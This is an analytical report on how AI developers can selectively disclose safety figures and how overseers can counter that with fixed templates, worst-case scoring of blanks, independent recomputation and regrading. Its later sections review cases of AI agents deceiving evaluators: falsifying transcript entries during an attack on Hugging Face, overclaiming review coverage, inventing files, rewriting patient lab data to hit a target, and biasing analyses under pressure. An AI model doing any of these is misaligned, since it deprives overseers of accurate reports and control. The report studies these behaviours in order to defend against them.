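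Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* with an argument about averages. Every company can prove its true rate, so none will choose a report that makes the overseer think worse of it than the truth would. If the overseer's beliefs are never too unfavorable and are right on average, they can't be too favorable to any company either.

### What the result assumes

Reading a missing figure as the worst one makes sense only if the overseer could verify the figure. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. The statement "Our agents are safe" is closer to the doctor's claim.

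Disclosure must also place little burden on companies. Otherwise, whether they disclose can depend on how sceptically the overseer reads silence. Suppose proving a rate is as bad for a company as having the overseer think its rate is 0.6 points higher. If the overseer reads silence as 3.5%, the 3% company does better by staying silent alongside the 4% company, and the reading is correct because it matches their average. If the overseer reads silence as 4%, the 3% company discloses, and the reading is again correct because only the 4% company stays silent.

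When disclosure is costly, old data can pass as new. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the hidden fact is the age of an observation. If certifying that age costs anything, holders of fresh observations may certify them, but holders of sufficiently stale ones stay silent. An overseer should therefore suspect that an undated safety figure is old. But Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full disclosure can survive a fixed cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Silence could then mean a result so bad that even a mediocre company would pay to show that its own was better.

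Scepticism matters most when the overseer can only approve or refuse. Suppose it approves any company with an expected rate of 3% or less. If all four stay silent, the expected rate is 2.5%, so the overseer approves them all, including the worst, and no company gains by disclosing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that discrete choices like this can stop the unravelling. If the overseer announces beforehand that it will refuse any silent company, the first three disclose and it refuses the fourth.

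### When the company might not have the figure

Unravelling also requires the overseer to know that the company has the figure. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

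The table applies this to the four companies, on the assumptions that each rate is equally likely and that a missing figure is unrelated to the company's true rate.

| Chance that a company has no figure | Companies that hide a figure they have | Average rate behind a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 4% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3% and 4% | 2.8% |

If rates can take any value, companies disclose only above some cut-off τ. Setting the cost of disclosure to zero in an equation that Bertomeu and colleagues give, the cut-off solves:

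q(μ − τ) = (1 − q) × ∫ F(x) dx, integrated up to τ

Here x is a company's share of clean tasks, μ is the average share, F(x) is the proportion of companies below x, and q is the chance that a company has no figure. The left side reflects what a company at the cut-off would gain from being mistaken for one without data, and the right side reflects what it would lose from being mistaken for a worse company that is hiding its data.

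Suppose clean shares are spread evenly between 96% and 100%. If 20% of companies have no figure, those with a figure hide it when it falls below a cut-off of about 97.2%, which is 31% of them. If only 1% have no figure, 9% of the others still hide theirs, so about nine in ten of the companies that report no figure have one.

According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the problem arises because the sender can't prove it lacks evidence. Complete logging largely removes lack of evidence as an excuse. If the agents' permit requires the company to log every task and the access each one had, either the data exist or the company has broken the rule. The overseer can check this without reading the logs, for instance by having the company file a daily count of records with a third party. The company could still say it hasn't finished labelling the tasks, so the rule also needs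 a deadline for labelling.

### A pooled rate as partial disclosure

A company that publishes only a pooled rate is like Grossman's seller with a vague label. The overseer can work out which rates in the hidden stratum are compatible with the pooled rate. If the pooled rate is P and the hidden stratum makes up a share w of the tasks, the highest possible rate in that stratum is P/w, capped at 100%.

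In the invented week, a pooled rate of 0.29% over 100,000 tasks means 290 violations. All or none of them could have occurred in the 10,000 tasks with write access, so the rate there could be anywhere from zero to 2.9%. The actual rate was 2.0%, so the worst-case figure of 2.9% is too high, but it is closer than the pooled 0.29%.

Each further figure narrows the range. If the company adds that 60,000 of the read-only tasks had 50 violations, at most 240 remain for the write-access tasks, so their violation rate is at most 2.4%. Once it reports all 90 read-only violations, the write-access rate must be 2.0%. Rounding widens the range, because a headline of "99.7% clean" is compatible with almost 350 violations, which would allow a write-access rate of nearly 3.5%.

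The bound is weak for small strata. A hidden stratum of 500 tasks could have a violation rate of 58%, and in one with 290 tasks or fewer, every task could be a violation. When several strata are missing, they can't all have their worst possible rates at once. Either of two hidden strata with 10,000 tasks each could have a rate of 2.9%, but their combined rate couldn't exceed 1.45%.

The same is true of averages. As in the earlier example of the deleted database, an average severity of 1.03 over 300 violations can include one violation with the maximum score of 10.

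### Whether readers infer bad news from silence

Real readers may not be as sceptical as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. They also asked both sides what they believed, to find out whether any failure came from the senders' expectations or the receivers' interpretation.

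Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Withholding therefore benefited senders, which was the main reason unravelling stopped partway.

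If the overseer assumes that any company that doesn't report its rate has a rate of 2.5%, the average for all four companies, then the companies with rates of 3% and 4% both stay silent. The overseer then underestimates their average rate by one percentage point.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people did not get repeated feedback. An overseer may also lack that feedback, since it seldom learns what a missing figure was. Professional regulators might be more suspicious than people playing a short game, but they also have many reports to read. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. A report could do this for an overseer by printing the worst possible value in place of a missing figure.

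Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Many of the published forecasts were bad news, which the classic models would rule out. The researchers estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely, so some silence probably reflects these costs as well as bad news. But they inferred the costs from managers' choices, and their model counts anything that discourages disclosure as a cost.

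Academic journals seem to accept some papers that omit relevant results. Maxwell Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, cites a review by Lenz and Sahn of observational studies in a leading political science journal. More than 30% of the sampled studies reached statistical significance only by adjusting for additional variables, and did not disclose or justify the resulting increase in the estimated effect. A reviewer who assumed the worst about a missing unadjusted result would have asked for it.

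### A template with no optional cells

The theory and the experiment both point to a fixed template. The overseer chooses the cells, and the company must fill in each one or give a reason from a short list, such as "no log", "not yet labelled" or "confidential". The template then scores a blank at the worst value consistent with the totals. Suppose the company in the invented week filed only its totals:

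| Required cell | Company's entry | Value the overseer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, all tasks | 290 in 100,000 | 0.29% |
| Violations, read-only tasks | Blank (not yet labelled) | 0.32% |
| Violations, write-access tasks | Blank (not yet labelled) | 2.9% |
| Tasks with a destructive event | Blank (confidential) | 290 |

Under the earlier plan, which suspended write access above 1.8%, this report would trigger a suspension. A company with a true write-access rate of 1.5% would fill in the cell to avoid suspension. A company with a true rate of 2.0% would lose access either way, but would still gain by showing that the rate wasn't 2.9% and that only three tasks destroyed data.

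Recording why a figure is missing helps the overseer respond. If the reason is "confidential", the overseer might send an inspector who has agreed to secrecy, and if it is "no log", the remedy is better logging. The reason shouldn't change the score, because the company would then pick the reason that scored best. In Kasy and Spiess's model of analysis plans, the decision-maker also assumes the worst about a result that the analyst promised and then withheld.

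### How a blank can help the reporter

A worst-case reader can still be misled, because a blank can make the alternative look bad. Rosenthal gives an example that amounts to the following, for 100 patients in two groups of 50:

- In one group, nobody recovers, with or without treatment.
- In the other group, 10 of the 40 treated patients recover, and so do five of the 10 untreated patients.

With the full data, a policymaker can see that treating everyone would cure 12.5% of patients and treating nobody would cure 25%. But suppose the researcher pools the two groups and reports only that 10 of 50 treated patients and 5 of 50 untreated patients recovered. The data then guarantee a recovery rate of only 10% if everyone is treated and 5% if nobody is, so a policymaker who compares worst cases wrongly chooses treatment.

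The researcher can get the same effect by hiding even less, withholding only the outcomes of those 10 untreated patients. The recovery rate with treatment is then exactly 12.5%, but the worst case without treatment is zero. Rosenthal proves that a researcher can steer a reader who assumes the worst to any choice, whatever the truth, if and only if all the choices have the same worst case before any data arrive. Knowing what the researcher wants may not help the reader then, because the researcher can find a disclosure that achieves that goal under every set of facts consistent with it.

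A developer that wanted approval for a new version could make it look safer by leaving out data on the old one. In the earlier comparison, the violation rate on write-access tasks was 1.6% for the old version and 2.0% for the new. If the old version's rate and totals are both missing, the worst reading is 100%, and the new version looks far safer. If the report gives the old version's totals of 840 violations and 50,000 write-access tasks, the worst reading is that all the violations occurred on those tasks, a rate of 1.68%, and the new version still looks worse.

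The overseer should therefore assume that a missing figure has whatever value most weakens the case for the reporter's request. If the company wants to replace the old version, the overseer should assume that any missing figure for the old version is the best possible one. A fallback with a limited worst case, such as keeping agents read-only, also helps. The choices then don't all have the same worst case, so the reporter can no longer steer the overseer to any choice regardless of the facts.

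### Honest gaps, too many cells and false entries

Scoring blanks at the worst value usually gives too high an estimate, and it punishes companies whose data is missing for innocent reasons. Suppose a company finds 150 violations in a stratum of 10,000 write-access tasks but has lost the logs of 50 other tasks in that 10,000. Counting those 50 as violations raises the rate from 1.5% to 2.0%, which is enough to suspend write access. If the gaps had nothing to do with the agents' behaviour, the true rate would be about 1.5%.

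The harshness is easier to defend when the company controls whether the data exist. If the overseer excused up to 50 lost logs a week, a company with a stake in the result could discard the 50 worst and report them lost, whereas excusing none would give every company a reason to maintain its logs. The overseer can still show both figures, allow time to reconstruct the missing tasks from other records, and treat the suspension as a precaution instead of a penalty. A stratum that contained no tasks should be marked "0 tasks" so that it isn't read as missing data.

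A template can also have too many cells. Four levels of access, ten departments and five grades of severity make 200 cells per report. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can review only k of a seller's N pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the k most favourable. The buyer correctly concludes that the remaining data are no better than the worst item shown, but learns little more. An overseer who reads only the first ten of 200 cells, in an order the company chose, is in much the same position.

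To avoid this, the overseer can put the cells that matter to its decision first and have software list the blanks. After the company has submitted all the cells, the overseer can also pick a few of the remaining ones at random to read closely. Very small strata should be merged under a rule set in advance, since a blank in a stratum of 100 tasks could otherwise count as 100% every week.

The most serious objection is that a company might falsify its entries. If the 4% company can safely write "1%", the unravelling argument fails. A strict template may encourage lying, because an honest blank counts as 4% and an undetected lie as 1%. Grossman's model rules out lies, and he argues that when verification is free, buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. An overseer could likewise treat an entry as blank if nobody can check it against the logs.

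When quality is too costly to verify, Grossman considers a warranty against something buyers can observe later, such as a car breaking down. In his model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them. A developer could similarly agree to pay for any data its agents destroy, and readers could learn something from a refusal. But this works only for harm that someone will notice and that the developer could afford to pay for.

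## The case for having someone else compute the figures

A company can make any reporting format misleading by falsifying entries, and labeling its own cases generously can have much the same effect without lying. Averages, tail measures, subgroup rates and templates all depend on whoever fills them in. The overseer, or a third party working for it, should therefore calculate the figures from the raw records.

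### Four degrees of independence

Suppose the company in the invented week reports that 150 of its 100,000 tasks had a violation left standing. An outsider could check this in four ways, each of which requires more access than the last:

1. **Rerunning the reporter's code** on the company's labelled data gives 150 again. This rules out invented numbers and arithmetic mistakes, but leaves all the company's choices in place.
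2. **Recomputing from the logs** lets the outsider set the exclusions, denominator, time window, weighting, baseline and order of figures. If it includes the 140 violations that the agents undid, the total is 290. It still relies on the company's labels.
3. **Regrading a random sample** takes away the company's control over what counts as a violation and how severe it is. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random tasks that the company's grader passed, and find four violations. About 200 of the 99,710 passed tasks then probably contain one, for a total of about 490. With only four found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500.
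4. **Collecting independent logs** takes away the company's control over which activity enters the record. For example, the database might keep its own list of deletions, which could show five unauthorised ones where the agents' logs show three.

If an outsider regrades a sample but the company calculates the rate, the company still makes some of the choices behind that rate, so the third check works best alongside the second.

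Regrading can change a headline figure greatly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's tests of GPT-5.4. The first estimate of the model's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and discounting those reduced the estimate to about six hours.

### What a random sample can find

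Random checks can verify the rates of common violations, but they are likely to miss rare disasters unless the sample is very large. If the true violation rate is p, a random sample of n cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing every violation, which is the same formula that gives the rule of three's upper bound. With a violation rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing a violation. With a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is only about 3%, and the outsider would need to read about 30,000 cases to raise it to 95%. In the invented week, three tasks in 100,000 destroyed data. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them less than 1% of the time, and the outsider would have to read about 63,000 tasks for a 95% chance.

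Measuring a rate also takes more cases than detecting that it isn't zero. Three violations in a sample of 300 suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

An outside reviewer can find more of the serious cases by reading a larger share of the tasks where they could occur. Suppose the reviewer reads one in 10 of the 10,000 write-access tasks and one in 100 of the 90,000 read-only tasks, or 1,900 in all. The reviewer would probably find about 20 violations among the write-access tasks and one among the read-only tasks.

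Dividing 21 by 1,900 gives a rate of 1.1%, nearly four times the true rate of 0.29%, because the sample contains so much risky work. To correct for this, each violation has to count for the number of tasks it represents:

(20 × 10 + 1 × 100) / 100,000 = 0.30%

In general, if N is the total number of tasks and πᵢ is the chance that task i had of entering the sample, the estimated rate is:

(1/N) × Σ 1/πᵢ

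The sum covers only the violations found. The estimate is right on average if every task that could contain a violation had some chance of selection and the outsider knows that chance. It is less precise for the lightly sampled work, because finding no read-only violations would change the result to 0.20%, and finding two would change it to 0.40%.

This sample would have a 27% chance of including at least one of the three destructive tasks, which is still poor but better than the chance of about 6% for a simple random sample of the same size. If only 600 tasks used a command that deletes or overwrites data, and the logs record those commands, the outsider could read all 600 and find all three. Each case found this way would count only once, because it wouldn't represent any unread tasks.

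The company should submit its logs and labels before it learns which tasks the outsider will read. Otherwise it could label those tasks carefully and the rest generously.

### What logs and code reveal

*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much an auditor can miss by reading only the finished report. The researchers tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that design experiments, run them and write papers about the results. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training.

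In one test, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a method tested honestly shouldn't score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In those runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and in one it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. It didn't disclose the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't disclose it either.

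The researchers also tested how each system chose which of its experiments to report. A system should choose using its training and validation results and use the test data only once, at the end. The researchers gave each system sets of five experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems therefore tended to favour experiments with high test scores, though Agent Laboratory did so much less.

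Other questionable choices seemed to come from habit. When the researchers offered two equally valid metrics and listed a particular one first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when the other would have looked better.

The researchers then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit the projects for four kinds of flaw. Half of the projects had the flaw it was checking for, and the researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand.

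| Evidence given to the auditor | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. Logs and code helped most with data leakage, where a system trains on the data meant for testing it. Accuracy there rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

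But the auditor had instructions written for each flaw, and flaws would probably be rarer in real reports. If only 5% of reports had a flaw, about 12% of the auditor's flags would be correct. An overseer could use such an auditor to decide which reports people should examine, but not to decide which companies had misreported.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and outside researchers both published accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the two can be compared. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had spent six days at OpenAI.

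| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the attack | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 700 agents took part |
| Communication between agents | 93% of the tasks they discussed came from 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Tampering with records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified entries |

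The first two rows are compatible. An overseer needs the number of servers to assess the damage to Hugging Face, but deciding whether to let thousands of agents run at once requires knowing how many took part. OpenAI's summary gives no total for the agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the outside count of 700 agents "instead of one or two" as a major correction.

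The two statements in the third row are harder to reconcile. They may refer to different logs, and all the falsified entries METR found were small tests. Even so, someone who had read only OpenAI's statement wouldn't expect about 7% of the transcripts to contain false entries.

The outside count also depended on which records OpenAI provided. METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

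This is a useful way to test whether a set of logs is complete, but both records came from OpenAI. METR couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack. Its work therefore combined recomputing and regrading, the second and third degrees of independence.

Hugging Face had independent logs of the intrusion and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The two companies then found they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for agents' reasoning on these evaluations, so a safety report based only on those monitors would have missed the incident.

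A company can limit what an independent count covers, even if the count is accurate. OpenAI also set the dates and questions for the outside investigation. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### What evaluators ask companies to report

Several organisations have proposed what safety reports should contain so that outsiders can judge them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers monitors that review agents' work after the fact. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring, and judged that neither had published enough for outsiders to assess it.

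Both companies test their monitors with planted cases called synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these cases, but not how often the cases reach a person, and later filters can discard a flagged case. GovAI asks companies to report four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
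- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection

Suppose a company monitors 95% of its outputs and its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks. If 60% of the attacks in monitored outputs reach a person and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the company would respond to about 46% of attacks (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8), but it could truthfully report only the 90% figure.

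How quickly a developer detects an incident can matter as much as whether it detects it at all. OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days later. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it tested them on an incident it already understood.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of a test, its methods, the exact system tested, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. If a model does the grading, they should also give its version and instructions and say how far people checked its work. In its playbook, OpenAI similarly asks outside evaluators to explain how they looked for cheating, refusals and broken tasks, and how any problems they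 found affected the score.

These lists make it harder to hide a choice, but a company that fills them in itself can still misstate the answers. An overseer could require the underlying records for each item, such as the synthetic attacks and the time of every alert.

### Cost and confidentiality

If each of the 1,900 sampled tasks took ten minutes to read, regrading them every week would occupy about eight full-time reviewers. Recomputing rates from labelled logs takes much less work once an overseer has the data. The overseer could therefore recompute the figures every week and regrade only some weeks, picked at random after the company has reported. The company would then have to label every week's tasks knowing that someone might check them.

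Confidentiality is an obstacle, since logs can contain trade secrets, personal data and instructions for attacks. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. An outsider can also work on the company's premises and take away only the results, as METR did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether any important removals remained unexplained, and it reported none beyond those it had marked.

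### Altered logs and shared blind spots

The falsified transcripts show that agents can sometimes change the records an outsider relies on. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not human investigators. But an outsider who reran the code, recomputed the rates and regraded samples would still take a convincing false entry as real.

The best protection is a second record that the agents can't alter, such as one held by the company whose systems they use. Filing a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a third party would also reveal later changes, though not entries that were false from the start.

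An outside grader may also miss the same violations as the company's grader. Suppose there are 100 violations and the company's grader misses 20. A second grader that catches 80% of violations, with errors independent of the first's, would find about 16 of those 20. A copy of the first grader might find none, and their perfect agreement would make the company's count look accurate.

The transcripts were too long for METR's researchers to read in full, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. In one case, the model described a deceptive action without making the deception clear. When METR asked a second copy to review the case, that copy suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. METR saw no specific evidence of deliberate deception, but couldn't rule it out. Models from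 other developers would help, as would planted cases and people who read some transcripts before seeing the AI's summary.

Outside investigators can have interests too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depends on companies agreeing to work with it. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that concern about discouraging future invitations had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. If an overseer could require that access, investigators would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

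## Whether AI systems select what they report

Outside checks, advance plans and fixed templates take time and money, so they are worthwhile only if AI reporters choose different figures than a neutral analyst would. If reporters already choose the same figures, an overseer could manage with a simple average and an occasional audit.

Studies of misleading reports by AI systems cover three faults that need different remedies. The table shows how each might look in the invented week of 100,000 tasks and 290 violations.

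| Fault | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The reporter counts 290 violations and writes 150 | Recounting the labelled logs |
| Overclaiming | The reporter opens 60,000 tasks and says that it graded all of them | The record of what it opened |
| Selection | The reporter calculates several true figures and leads with 99.993% because it looks safest | Rerunning the reporter with different logs or different stakes |

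Only selection is what this report calls selective aggregation, and the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for fabrication and overclaiming.

### Fixed facts, different goals

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) came closest to testing for selection. It uses 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario has six facts that the model must treat as true, three favouring the institution's goal and three against it. Every model summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that gave it a role at the institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Neither set of instructions told the model to hide anything.

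The researchers then compared the two summaries on five measures. Each number in the table is the score with the goal minus the score without it, so zero means the goal made no difference on average.

| Measure | What it scores | GPT-5.4 | Largest shift among 12 model configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.000 | 0.031 |
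| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts, minus share about adverse facts | 0.015 | 0.146 |
| Ordering | How often a favourable fact comes before an adverse one | 0.061 | 0.171 |
| Specificity | Share of the original numbers that the summary leaves out | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Framing | Average wording score, from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it) | 0.196 | 0.305 |

Dropping one of the three adverse facts would shift the selection score by a third, so GPT-5.4's score means the goal hardly ever led it to drop one. Its framing score means roughly one statement in five moved a step in the goal's favour, for example from a maximum cost of "$8,900" to "just $8,900". The framing shift was significant for all 12 configurations and the ordering shift for 11.

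Across the models, the share of adverse facts included fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%, a drop of about five of the 480 adverse facts each model saw. An overseer who checked only that every fact was present would have passed nearly all of these summaries. In a safety report, a rule about which figure comes first would address the shift in order, while requiring every figure to appear would have changed little.

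But six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had little reason to leave any out. A model reporting on 100,000 logs has to leave out almost everything, and it also chooses which figures to calculate, a choice JANUS doesn't test. The goals in JANUS also concern an institution's products or policies, and a model might behave differently when the facts are about its own conduct.

Distortion also varied by setting, with most models showing almost none in legal scenarios and more in media, workplace and finance scenarios. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal settings prompt a more cautious style. A formal filing to a regulator might therefore be less slanted than a weekly dashboard for managers, although the study tested neither.

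### Choosing the calculation

An analyst can produce a favourable but accurate figure by choosing how to calculate it. *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a draft paper by Allen and Peterson (2026), tested this with simulated prices from 50 hospitals before and after a merger. The simulation included price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments and none in three others. By the end of the period, the average rise was about 8.3% in the affected departments and 4.2% across all six. A standard analysis of the whole period gives 1.8%, because the rises built up gradually. Each figure is correct for a particular question, like the violation rates in the invented week.

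Allen and Peterson gave 14 models the data with one of three requests: determine the effect, show that hospitals raised prices, or show that they didn't. They collected 2,160 responses, half of them using a version of the data about shops. The best models' estimates generally moved towards the requested result. The request to show no rise strongly reduced the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

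The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted their estimates most under pressure. If this holds for safety reports, choosing the most capable model to write them could make the figures more sensitive to what the developer wants. But the measure may exaggerate the pattern, because it divides each shift by the model's neutral estimate. A fall of one percentage point counts as a 50% shift from an estimate of 2%, but only a 5% shift from a very inaccurate estimate of 20%.

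*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises another experiment, in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results. Under plain requests, the agents' estimates stayed stable. When the researchers directly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a reworded request presented searching for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and reported inflated results. The inflation was greater where the study's design left more room for choice.

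The milder wording in Allen and Peterson's study may have worked for a similar reason, since "I want to show" doesn't sound like a request for misconduct. An overseer who asks for a range of defensible analyses is also asking the agent to search, which is another reason to set the list of analyses beforehand.

Balani and Panda also ran their own experiment, in which a model interpreted four summaries of results under four different instructions, 30 times for each combination. When told to be brutally critical, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look for anything significant in a study too small to settle the question, it misread the result in all 30 responses. Most of these concluded that there was no effect, when the data couldn't establish whether there was one. Pressure can therefore cause errors that don't serve the person applying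 it, and an overseer can't correct for flattery simply by telling the reporter to be harsh.

A blog post by Vaughan (2026), *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, describes a related result from a benchmark of social science studies. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex agent from 62.1% to 74.1% on studies that could be reproduced, but lowered its detection of those that couldn't from 90% to 60%. An agent would produce both changes if it simply called more studies reproducible, without getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

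Most of these studies can't show whether a model chose a calculation because of its result or because the request changed. The replay test by Gunsilius and colleagues can, because it keeps the request the same and varies the data. They used data from a 1994 minimum-wage study and asked agents for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. So selection happens, at least when someone asks for an impressive result, but it varies between models.

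### Agents' reports on their own work

The evidence about self-reports is stronger, but it mostly concerns overclaiming and fabrication. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The prompts didn't pressure the models or ask them to hide anything.

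The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. By this generous standard, agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They described those incomplete reviews as follows:

- In 409 runs (52.8%), the agent falsely claimed that it had reviewed everything.
- In 213 runs (27.5%), it didn't mention the gap.
- In 152 runs (19.6%), it admitted the gap.

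Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Requiring agents to delegate some of the work to other agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

An overclaim like this can produce a false safety rate without selection. Suppose the reporter in the invented week opens 60,000 tasks, finds 174 violations, and says that it graded all 100,000. It would report a violation rate of 0.17% instead of 0.29%. Asking for more subgroups wouldn't reveal the problem, but comparing the claim with the record of opened files would.

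The 213 silent omissions are closer to selection, because the agent left out a fact that would have made its work look worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest the cause may be training that rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this. They made the tasks demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably cause the behaviour, so the percentages don't describe agents' work in general.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents admit that they can't complete a task, using 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or files that lacked the necessary information. When agents couldn't open a file, the share of responses that didn't report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. Some agents created a fake file and presented it as the one they were supposed to download. These models are now old, but the study is still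 relevant to designing report templates. Strict output formats made the deception more frequent, so reporters should be penalized less for an honest blank than for an invented number.

Misleading self-reports also occur in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. That percentage is a share of episodes, not of sessions, and it doesn't show how many of the inaccurate reports involved true but selected facts.

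### Pressure from targets

A performance target gives an agent a reason to improve the figures it reports, so experiments with targets are relevant to safety reports. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, a reward, a gap in checking or a conflict between goals. All nine models deceived more often in the second version, in all three kinds of task. In long tasks where the facts changed partway through, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1%, the second lowest of the nine, to 99.6%, the highest. An overseer therefore can't assume a model that rarely deceives in neutral tests will report honestly when its figures have consequences. The rates include many kinds of deception, such as fabricated evidence, so they don't measure how often models select what they report.

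ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios, gives agents a target that conflicts with a rule. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 met the criteria. It rewrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients and described the changes as data corrections. The resulting count of eligible patients would look normal in a report, even though it relied on fabricated results.

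Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models on two versions of each of these scenarios, one ordering the agent to achieve the result and one only describing the target. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok-4.20 had them in 62.8% of all its runs and 56.4% of those that only described the target. Because both versions include a target, the benchmark can't show what the agents would have done without one.

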